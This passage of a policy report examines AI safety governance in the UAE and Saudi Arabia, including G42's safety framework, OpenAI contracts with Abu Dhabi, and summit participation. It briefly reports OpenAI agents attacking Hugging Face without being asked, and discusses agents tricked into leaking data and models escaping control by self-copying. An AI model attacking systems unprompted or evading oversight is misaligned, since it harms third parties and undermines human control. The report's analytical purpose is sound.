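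The government chose to find out first whether the models understood the country. The project needed no developer's permission, since anyone can type a question into a public chatbot, and the government could have added questions about weapons or hacking. The answers would have revealed something, though much less than a test with the developer's help.

Neither state places comparable requirements on companies for training frontier models. Developers do not have to announce large training runs, submit models for testing or report what their agents have done to others, although SDAIA's draft Responsible AI Policy would require some of this before release. According to Al Bayan, Al Olama told CNBC in October that the UAE already applies proactive rules that don't restrict companies, and that no other country has similar rules. He did not name the rules, at least in that account. The UAE has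 no general AI law, as the commentary on Mondaq points out, so he may have meant the content rules and the controls on the government's own agents.

### What G42 has promised

G42 and TII were among twenty companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024. Signatories agreed to assess the severe risks of their models, set thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable, and publish a framework explaining how they would respond. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below the threshold, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Eight of the twenty had published no framework when that paper came out.

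G42 published its framework in February 2025, days before the next summit. TII does not appear to have published one, and it is not among the twelve companies listed in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models. TII can fairly say that its newer models are too small to be dangerous in the ways the commitments describe, and publishing a two-page document to that effect would have kept its promise. HUMAIN is not on the list either, but it has broken no promise because it did not exist at the time of the Seoul summit.

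G42 sets thresholds for two dangerous abilities, helping with biological weapons and automating cyberattacks. It lists autonomous operation and advanced manipulation as possible later additions. If a model crosses a threshold, G42 adds safeguards from two scales of four levels each:

- **Deployment safeguards** start with basic measures and move up to real-time monitoring and filters on what users ask. Higher levels add attempts by G42's own testers to misuse the model, and a release in stages.
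- **Security safeguards** start with none, for models safe enough to publish openly. Higher levels add access controls, then encryption of the weights and a rule that several people must approve access to them.

The order of the list matters for case B. A threshold for cyberattacks would cover the skill that OpenAI's agents used against Hugging Face. But nobody had asked them to attack, so a threshold for autonomous operation would better match what went wrong.

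A Frontier AI Governance Board decides whether G42's models comply with the company's safety framework and investigates when they don't. Aletihad's *G42 publishes its Frontier AI Safety Framework* (2025) names the board's members, all of whom worked at G42. The company also promised internal audits, annual outside reviews and public transparency reports (G42, 2025). Outside reviews are useful only if the reviewers can publish findings the company dislikes, and G42 has not said publicly that they can.

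The best-known detailed rating of the framework comes from SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, many taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

| Part of the framework | G42 | Median of 12 | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
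| Identifying risks | 17% | 16% | 26% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Treating risks | 24% | 21% | 41% |
| Governance | 38% | 20% | 49% |
| Overall | 24% | 18% | 34% |

G42 came third overall, behind Anthropic and OpenAI and ahead of Meta, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It had the highest score, 90%, for describing how well it would protect a model's weights at each level of danger. This matters because G42 expects to house other developers' models.

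The ranking deserves some caution, however, because SaferAI helped G42 write the framework and an organisation is likely to approve of its own advice. The paper discloses this help in a footnote. The scores also measure what the companies wrote down, and the researchers could not check whether the companies followed it. Even the top score was only about a third of the maximum.

A larger problem is that the framework covers G42's own models, and those it has published so far, such as its Arabic model Jais, are far below the frontier. If OpenAI trained a frontier model at Stargate UAE (case A), G42 would be the landlord, and nothing in its summary of the framework requires it to ask a tenant about thresholds. G42's most detailed promises therefore apply to the models least likely to need them. Its contracts with tenants could close this gap.

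Emirati law does not penalize G42 for ignoring its own framework. California's 2025 law lets the state fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its published framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. Without such a law, a company like G42 can also weaken its commitments, as other developers have done. In a July 2026 review, an expert panel for the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

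### Abu Dhabi as OpenAI's customer

Governments can also set conditions as buyers. On 2 November 2026, Abu Dhabi signed its group of agreements with OpenAI after Crown Prince Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed met Sam Altman. One, called Machine-Readable Government, will translate a set of the emirate's rules into a form that software can apply. OpenAI's models will then help officials check whether permit and certificate applications meet the rules. The National reported that a pilot on food imports is already running at the emirate's agriculture and food safety authority.

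Under a separate five-year agreement, OpenAI's local partner Inception42 will help government bodies, companies and schools adopt Frontier, an OpenAI platform for running AI agents. The name doesn't mean that anyone will train a frontier model. The state fund Mubadala will use OpenAI's systems to analyse investments and spot risks, and ADNOC signed a deal with OpenAI and G42 to use Frontier (Gnana, 2026, *Adnoc signs agreement with OpenAI and G42 to deploy Frontier AI*).

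Abu Dhabi set conditions on the permit project. OpenAI's models will run on servers in the UAE, and an official makes the final decision. The system must also trace each assessment to the rule behind it, so an importer whose shipment is rejected could, in principle, learn which rule it broke. These conditions protect the emirate's data and its control over its own decisions.

The published accounts don't mention any right for Abu Dhabi to test a new model before OpenAI switches to it, or to be told promptly when OpenAI's agents misbehave elsewhere. The contracts are not public and may include both rights. If they don't, the emirate missed an easy opportunity, because a customer has the most influence over a supplier just before signing a five-year contract. The federal government is in a stronger position because seventeen companies have joined its FedAI platform, and it could refuse new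 work to any partner that rejected a safety condition.

Officials are more demanding about the agents themselves. Abu Dhabi's Department of Government Enablement, which leads the permit project, is putting safeguards around AI in more than 50 government bodies. Najyb Al Maskari, who runs its cybersecurity operations, told Khaleej Times (*AI agents could be tricked into accessing sensitive UAE government data*, 2026) that these include monitoring, audits and the ability to shut down a model that misbehaves. He worries most about an attacker tricking an agent into handing over financial records or transferring money as if someone had authorised it.

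Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, the federal government's head of cybersecurity, made a similar complaint in June, saying that everybody was moving towards AI without considering the existing checklists of good practice (Khaleej Times' *Top UAE official warns against unsafe AI systems, calls for cyber 'hygiene'* (2026)). He may have meant private companies as well as ministries, but his warning came two months after the Cabinet told departments that it would judge them on speed.

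### The July attack and the calls to slow down

No Emirati agency is known to have issued new rules or opened an inquiry because of the attack on Hugging Face. Al Olama discussed the recent incidents in an October interview with CNBC, where he acknowledged some risk but said that people were greatly exaggerating what AI systems could do, and dismissed the gloomiest predictions. He also objected to AI companies calling themselves "labs", because the word makes them sound like charities working for the public good when they are businesses seeking revenue. He said the real question was how to hold them accountable.

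That is a fair point, and Al Olama chairs the authority that could propose a law to act on it.

Six days later, at a World Economic Forum meeting in Dubai, he sounded more worried. The National's *'Minimise catastrophes'* (2026) reports him saying that if AI ever "exits the sandbox and goes and harms people", it would take a long time to regain the public's trust. The two statements are consistent if his main fear is that Emiratis will lose confidence in AI services. An agent that wrongly cancelled thousands of residence permits would damage that confidence far more than an attack on a company in New York.

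Elsewhere in the UAE, much of the public comment on the attack came from security companies. Aleksandar Valjarevic, chief executive of HelpAG, a cybersecurity company affiliated with the telecoms group e&, told Khaleej Times (*As AI agent use grows in the UAE*, 2026) that such incidents should not happen if organisations apply basic security controls. He is probably right about many break-ins, but OpenAI, which employs many security engineers, expects agents that compromise infrastructure to become more common.

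In Saudi Arabia, the closest thing to a response is the September statement by SDAIA's spokesman that autonomous agents need registered emergency stops. It came two months after the attack on Hugging Face and may have been partly a reaction to it. The cybersecurity authority's draft guidelines, which cover agents, came out in July, so officials must have written most of them before anyone knew about the attack.

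More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition in July for a mechanism to slow AI development, and Altman told Time that it was a good moment to slow down, according to Khaleej Times' *AI race only speeding up, not slowing down, say industry executives* (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic also wanted a slower pace, but only to the extent that American companies could still stay ahead of China.

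Emirati officials rejected the idea of slowing AI development. Al Olama told CNBC that the UAE would not do so or ask companies to stop. In Dubai, he said of the debate, "that train has left the station", citing President Trump's determination to beat China. Faisal Al Bannai had already predicted that nobody would slow down.

A small country can't pause the AI race by itself, because a developer turned away from Abu Dhabi could train its model in Texas. But a slowdown agreed by several governments would work only if the countries with large data centres reported what was running in them. The UAE's position would therefore matter a good deal, and its minister has already said he is not interested in a slowdown.

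### Growth, security and prestige

Money is the most obvious motive. Between the start of 2024 and November 2025, the UAE's AI sector received nearly 543 billion dirhams ($148 billion), including 100 billion for Stargate UAE, according to figures publicised with Al Olama's launch of "AI in the Ring". Saudi Arabia needs new income even more, because oil still pays for much of its budget, and DGA Group describes the digital economy as central to the kingdom's plans for growth outside oil. A regulator that delayed one large tenant might drive others away, and the finance ministry would see the loss within months.

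Security considerations favor the same approach. American companies with billions of dollars of equipment in Abu Dhabi give Washington another reason to defend the UAE and keep selling it chips, but the war with Iran has shown that they also make the country a target. Al Olama said in November that the conflict had only changed some plans and that the UAE was "doubling down" on infrastructure.

The influence of prestige is harder to measure. Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister who runs the task force on government agents, called the project a "national, sovereign, and strategic undertaking to build the world's best government", in The Media Line's *UAE Moves To Put AI Agents at the Center of Government*. Officials who talk this way want to be first, and being first with a strict inspectorate has less appeal than being first with AI agents. Al Olama said in 2025 that the UAE had adopted "acceleration"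 as its ethos, but that it should not sacrifice regulation to innovation (Zawya's *'UAE's AI ethos is acceleration'* (2025)).

An accident would damage all three. If investigators traced a serious attack to a tenant at Stargate UAE, G42 could lose foreign customers and the trust of the American officials who must decide in April 2027 whether the company keeps its access to chips. But that loss is uncertain and in the future, while the cost of turning away a tenant is immediate. Most governments, including elected ones, handle such choices badly.

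The adoption targets may give the state stronger reasons to ask how foreign models behave, because it will rely on them more. A government that hands half its services to agents will be among the first harmed when they fail, and its control tower and its list of services closed to agents suggest that it knows this. But the state's interest as a user would lead it to test for only some of the dangers, since a passport office needs a model that is reliable and hard to trick but doesn't need to know whether the model could help someone make a pathogen.

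### What could make strictness pay

Customers could supply part of the missing incentive. G42 and HUMAIN both want to sell computing power to foreign companies and governments, and a European bank must answer to its supervisor for the suppliers it uses. If such buyers insisted on logs, incident reports and evidence that other tenants' AI agents could not reach their data, meeting a national standard would help a data centre win their business. Banks in the DIFC supplied this kind of incentive for financial regulation in Dubai. So far, foreign clients seem to ask Gulf data centres about price, power, chips and data location.

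European law could also make a modest rule easy for developers to follow. Any developer that sells a powerful general-purpose model in the EU has to satisfy the AI Act, wherever it trained the model. It can show compliance by signing a code of practice, which requires it to give its safety framework to the EU's AI Office. The UAE or Saudi Arabia could require the same document from any developer whose training run exceeds a set size. No serious developer would move a training run to avoid sharing that document, and the regulator would at least learn that the run was happening.

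Insurers are a more distant possibility. Data centre insurance mostly covers damage to the building and its equipment, so insurers care about fire and missiles and have no reason to ask what the tenants' agents are doing to other people's computers. That would change if the operator were liable for the harm those agents caused. However, since late 2025 several American insurers have asked their regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from ordinary business policies.

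The UAE has already dealt with a similar problem in nuclear power. A 2012 federal law makes the operator of the Barakah nuclear plant liable for nuclear damage up to 450 million special drawing rights (a little over $600 million), without victims having to prove fault, and requires it to carry insurance or other financial security. A similar law for large data centres would help the foreign victim in case B, who would otherwise have to prove who was at fault for the attack. It would also give an insurer a commercial reason to inspect the site, and the insurer could employ its own experts abroad. G42 would object that a landlord can't watch everything its tenants do, and a fair law would let it recover the money from the tenant responsible.

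Al Olama said in November that the UAE would introduce standards designating data centres as critical infrastructure, with measures to protect them in a conflict (Khaleej Times' *UAE AI minister Al Olama sees industry consolidating* (2026)). He was talking about physical threats to the buildings. The government could also require operators to keep logs of their tenants' AI agents and report break-ins, and could add both duties before it publishes the standards.

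## Participation in AI safety summits and international bodies

In May 2024, ministers from the UAE and Saudi Arabia joined a statement recognising that governments have a role in setting up frameworks to manage the risks of frontier AI in their own countries.

### Who signed what

The statement came out of a series of AI summits that began at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023 and continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The official lists of signatories appear in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), the statement of the AI Action Summit (2025) in Paris, and the New Delhi text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026). The table also lists other international AI bodies and declarations, including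 two that neither country has joined.

| Date | Text or body | UAE | Saudi Arabia | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Yes | Yes | Safety principles |
| Nov 2023 | UNESCO-linked AI ethics centre, Riyadh | No | Host | Ethics |
| May 2024 | Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group | Yes | Not at that date | Safety principles |
| May 2024 | Seoul Statement of Intent on AI safety science | No | No | Safety testing |
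| May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | Yes | Yes | Safety principles |
| Nov 2024 | International Network of AI Safety Institutes | No | No | Safety testing |
| Jan 2025 | Advisory panel, International AI Safety Report | Nominee | Nominee | Safety evidence |
| Feb 2025 | Paris statement | Yes | No | Promotion |
| Jan 2026 | Pax Silica | Yes | In early talks | Trade and supply chains |
| Feb 2026 | UN scientific panel on AI | One member | None listed | Safety evidence |
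| Feb 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | Yes | Yes | Promotion |
| By Feb 2026 | Global Partnership on AI | Not at that date | Yes | Ethics |
| Apr 2026 | Global Privacy Assembly | DIFC commissioner, earlier | SDAIA | Ethics and privacy |
| June 2026 | Joint Statement on AI Opportunities | Yes | Not known | Promotion |
| July 2026 | Open Secure AI Alliance | G42 | Not known | Promotion |
| Nov 2026 | Children First Declaration | Yes | Not known | Safety principles |
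| Nov 2026 | San Francisco Declaration | Yes | No | Trade and supply chains |
| Nov 2026 | Bridgetown summit on AI safety | Minister attended | Not known | Safety principles |

Half of the eighteen entries concern safety, but the only two about testing models are the two that neither country has joined.

### What the summit texts ask of governments

Governments at the Bletchley summit resolved to identify shared risks from frontier AI and to build policies to address them, including tools for safety testing and more public-sector expertise. They set no deadline and accepted that approaches would differ with "national circumstances", so a government that is still considering its policies can claim to be keeping the commitment.

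The Seoul Ministerial Statement is more specific. Ministers recognised their "increasing role in promoting credible external evaluations" of frontier models that developers build in their countries and that could pose severe risks, such as helping non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, or escaping human control, for example by copying themselves without permission. If a developer trains a frontier model at Stargate UAE or Oxagon, the host government has already acknowledged a part in getting outsiders to test it. But "promoting" is a weak verb, and Faisal Al Bannai's October call for independent testing would arguably satisfy it.

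The ministers also hoped to develop proposals before the Paris summit for thresholds at which a model's risks become severe. The Paris statement contains no such thresholds, and neither Gulf government is known to have proposed any. Stickings (2024) reported in *UAE developers join Google and Microsoft in global AI safety pledge* that G42 and TII made separate promises about thresholds at Seoul.

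The same month, the UAE joined the Friends Group of the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 had started in Japan a year earlier. Al Olama said it was the only Arab member (Combs, 2024, *UAE selected for Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group*). The process has a voluntary code of conduct under which developers test for weapons risks and for models that replicate themselves or train other models. The code is for developers, so the UAE took on few obligations by joining. Since 2025 the OECD has invited developers to publish reports on how they follow the code, and G42 or TII could file one without any government's approval.

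Saudi Arabia does not appear among the signatories of the Paris summit statement, and no public explanation is known. Its absence is weak evidence about its attitude to safety, because the United States and Britain did not sign either. The statement prioritised wider access to AI, innovation and sustainability, and British officials complained that it contained too little on governance and national security.

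The commitments made at New Delhi were softer still. Every initiative in the declaration is voluntary, and the passage on security favours "industry-led voluntary measures". Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that 88 countries and organisations had endorsed the declaration at its release, and the Indian ministry's list now has 92, including both Gulf states. China, Russia, the United States and Iran also endorsed it. Weeks later, Iranian strikes damaged data centres in the UAE.

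The next summit in the series will apparently be in Geneva, though this report's only source for that is a copy of Wikipedia's article *AI Safety Summit 2023*. Before then, Barbados and the UN held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown in November 2026. Noura Al Kaabi, an Emirati minister of state, spoke at a round table there about AI that reflects local languages and heritage, according to WAM's *Noura Al Kaabi participates in Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety* (2026). She also described AI lessons in Emirati schools, the Falcon models and a project that uses satellite images to spot threats to heritage sites. WAM reported no remarks on dangerous models, although it may have left some out.

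### The network that tests models

Governments work together on testing in a smaller group, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which includes neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024. A year later it renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made Britain coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its membership was the same when it met in Seoul in July 2026 (AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026)).

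The International Network of AI Safety Institutes does not appear to have published rules for admitting members. Its 2024 mission statement described members as technical organisations and included "government mandated offices" as well as full institutes. The network grew out of the Seoul Statement of Intent, which ten countries and the EU joined (UK government, *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science*, 2024). Germany and Italy joined the statement but were not initial members of the network, while Kenya became an initial member without having joined the statement (CSIS, *The AI Safety Institute International Network*, 2024).

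Kenya is a member and is much poorer than either Gulf state, so money is unlikely to be the obstacle to joining. Applicants seem mainly to need a public office that evaluates advanced models. The UAE's National AI Test and Validation Lab comes closest to this. Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, the government's cybersecurity chief, called it a "sovereign capability" when he announced it, according to WAM. In Saudi Arabia, the obvious candidate is SDAIA, especially if its draft policy requires it to accredit developers' tests. Neither government is publicly known to have applied, gained observer status or signed a testing agreement with a member institute.

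Staying outside is less of a disadvantage for them than it might seem, because the members publish some of their work. In July the members completed their first joint guidance for outside evaluators, on topics such as choosing benchmarks and eliciting a model's actual capabilities. France's institute published advice for testers with few resources. It recommends first identifying the decision a test should inform, then starting with light tests that show where closer testing is needed. This approach would suit the Emirati lab, which is due to test many agents.

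The more sensitive material is harder to get. Canada's institute argued that evaluators should be as open as possible but withhold hazardous data on biological, chemical and cyber risks, and details of successful attacks on a model's safeguards. Members can presumably share some of this with institutes they trust, but a Gulf tester would have to build or buy it.

### Seats on scientific panels

Both countries have members on the government-nominated panel that advises the International AI Safety Report, a survey of research on AI risks chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists Fahad Albalawi of SDAIA as the Saudi nominee and Marwan Alserkal of the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs as the Emirati nominee. Both governments nominated members again for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

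Asharq Al-Awsat's headline, *Saudi Arabia Participates in Drafting the International AI Safety Report 2026*, overstates the country's role, since the panel gave "technical feedback only". Panel members are also supposed to share and promote the findings in their own countries, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, a notice listing them. SDAIA has now commented on two editions, so somebody there should know the evidence on dangerous abilities well. But its own risk framework scores rare disasters leniently, which suggests that this knowledge has not spread far within the agency.

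The UN has a separate scientific panel on AI. The General Assembly appointed its 40 members for three years from 12 February 2026, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), which lists an expert from the UAE but none from Saudi Arabia. Nukta's *UAE joins UN's independent AI scientific panel* identifies the UAE expert as Tuka Alhanai. Members serve "in their personal capacity", according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, so Alhanai is free to disagree with the UAE government, although Nukta reports that the country will be "represented".

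Al Olama and Latifa Al-Abdulkarim, a Saudi computer scientist and Shura Council member, both sat on the body that recommended this panel in 2024. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which accompanies the panel, is open to every member state.

### Ethics in Riyadh, supply chains in Abu Dhabi

Most of the international bodies Saudi Arabia has joined deal with ethics and data protection, and SDAIA usually represents it. SDAIA's president, Abdullah Alghamdi, told the New Delhi summit that the kingdom was the first Arab member of the Global Partnership on AI, according to Riyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia Becomes First Arab Member of Global AI Partnership* (2026). The partnership has more than 40 member countries and is hosted by the OECD (Digital Watch's *Saudi Arabia steps into global AI leadership to shape AI future*). Since 2024 its members have been countries that adhere to the OECD's AI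 principles, so joining should mean that Saudi Arabia accepts these principles, which are not binding. Saudi Arabia also ranks third in the world for policies submitted to the OECD's AI observatory, with more than 60, though this measures only the volume of policy.

In April 2026 SDAIA joined the Global Privacy Assembly, a forum of data protection authorities, according to Arab News' *Saudi AI authority to boost global data protection efforts* (2026). Under the assembly's rules, members should have appropriate autonomy and independence. Few of the other bodies in the table have such a condition. But the assembly can do little more than read an applicant's founding laws, so it has no way to find out whether SDAIA would fine HUMAIN.

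The kingdom also works closely with UNESCO. The Cabinet approved an International Center for AI Research and Ethics in Riyadh in July 2023, and UNESCO recognised it that November as one of its more than 100 affiliated centres. According to Middle East AI News' *Saudi cabinet approves ICAIRE statute*, the centre works on research, ethics awareness, education in developing countries and policy recommendations, none of which involves examining models built by others. SDAIA has also joined UNESCO's network of AI supervisory authorities (SceneNow's *Saudi Arabia Joins UNESCO Network of AI Supervisory Authorities*), which could be more useful than the centre because it gives SDAIA a formal channel to regulators abroad.

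SDAIA also runs its own event, the Global AI Summit in Riyadh. The 2024 summit produced a charter of AI ethics for the Islamic world, but the event is also a venue for announcing partnerships and promoting products.

The UAE joined Pax Silica on 14 January 2026 as its ninth signatory, according to Computer Weekly's *UAE signs Pax Silica declaration to advance AI-era security*. The American-led group aims to secure the supply of chips, minerals and energy for AI. Saeed Al Hajeri, the minister who signed for the UAE, said members could get faster American approval for investments and "seats on the table" (The National's *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica to boost AI goals* (2026)). Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary who signed with him, said talks with Saudi Arabia were in their "early stages".

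The UAE's delegation to Pax Silica's June summit in Washington included G42, Core42, MGX and the telecoms regulator, TDRA, according to Gulf News' *UAE, US deepen AI and technology partnership at Pax Silica Summit*. There the UAE joined 35 countries in a Joint Statement on AI Opportunities. In November it signed the group's San Francisco Declaration alongside nine countries, including Britain, Israel and Qatar. Saudi Arabia was not among those present, according to The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026). Signatories agreed to protect AI technology, including software and knowledge, from theft and illicit transfer. This wording is broad enough that it could cover model weights, but, like the American chip conditions, it would not restrict what an authorised developer trains.

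In July 2026, G42 joined the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group started by Nvidia. *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia* (Combs, 2026) quotes G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, as saying that "frontier open models are essential". His statement is in some tension with G42's own safety framework, under which only models that are safe enough should be released without protection for their weights. The two are compatible if someone tests each open model before release.

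Pax Silica offers the UAE faster investment approvals and a closer relationship with its chip supplier, and G42 sent people to the Pax Silica summit. The safety bodies offer neither country such immediate benefits, so the number of entries in the table is a poor guide to the two governments' interests.

### Contacts, standing and domestic rules

One argument for attending summits is that it creates contacts. At Bletchley, Alghamdi met Britain's AI minister and a senior UNESCO official (Arab News, *Saudi Arabia is one of 28 countries to sign Bletchley Declaration*, 2023). TII also sent people (UK government, *AI Safety Summit confirmed governments and organisations*). In case B, where agents in a Gulf data centre are attacking a European company, an official in Riyadh who already knows whom to call in London could save hours.

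Signatures also give domestic reformers something to cite. *AI needs more than market forces to keep it safe* (2026), an editorial in The National, praised the UAE's declarations and called for "rigorous testing, independent safety assessments" and for turning such commitments into rules. Given who owns the newspaper, its editors presumably thought this was safe to print. An Emirati civil servant who wanted outside tests of models trained at Stargate UAE could quote both the editorial and the Seoul statement.

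Critics would argue that the UAE and Saudi governments gain a reputation for responsibility, which they can use to attract investors, without taking on any obligations. The summit texts set no deadlines or penalties, and the summits have no equivalent of the IAEA's or FATF's inspection visits.

In fairness to the UAE and Saudi Arabia, the summit texts are just as weak for everyone else. But Britain, Japan, Singapore and several other countries that attended the same summits have set up institutes to test models. The summits seem to have helped governments that already wanted such an institute, and neither Gulf government has shown that it wants one.

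There is no known case of participation in these bodies changing a binding AI rule in either country. A College of Europe brief notes that the risk tiers in SDAIA's ethics principles closely resemble those in the EU's AI Act, but SDAIA published the principles two months before the Bletchley summit and could have copied European law without taking part in any of these bodies. The UAE released its AI charter within weeks of the Seoul summit, but the charter is not binding. The UAE signed the Children First Declaration, which aims to protect minors from untested models, in Paris in November 2026, ten months after its federal law on protecting children online took effect. The United States changed an important rule on chip exports six months after the UAE joined Pax Silica, but BIS cited export controls and military help as the reasons.

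SDAIA's draft Responsible AI Policy could become the first exception. Its requirement for tests before release resembles what ministers endorsed in Seoul, although SDAIA is not known to have credited the summit.
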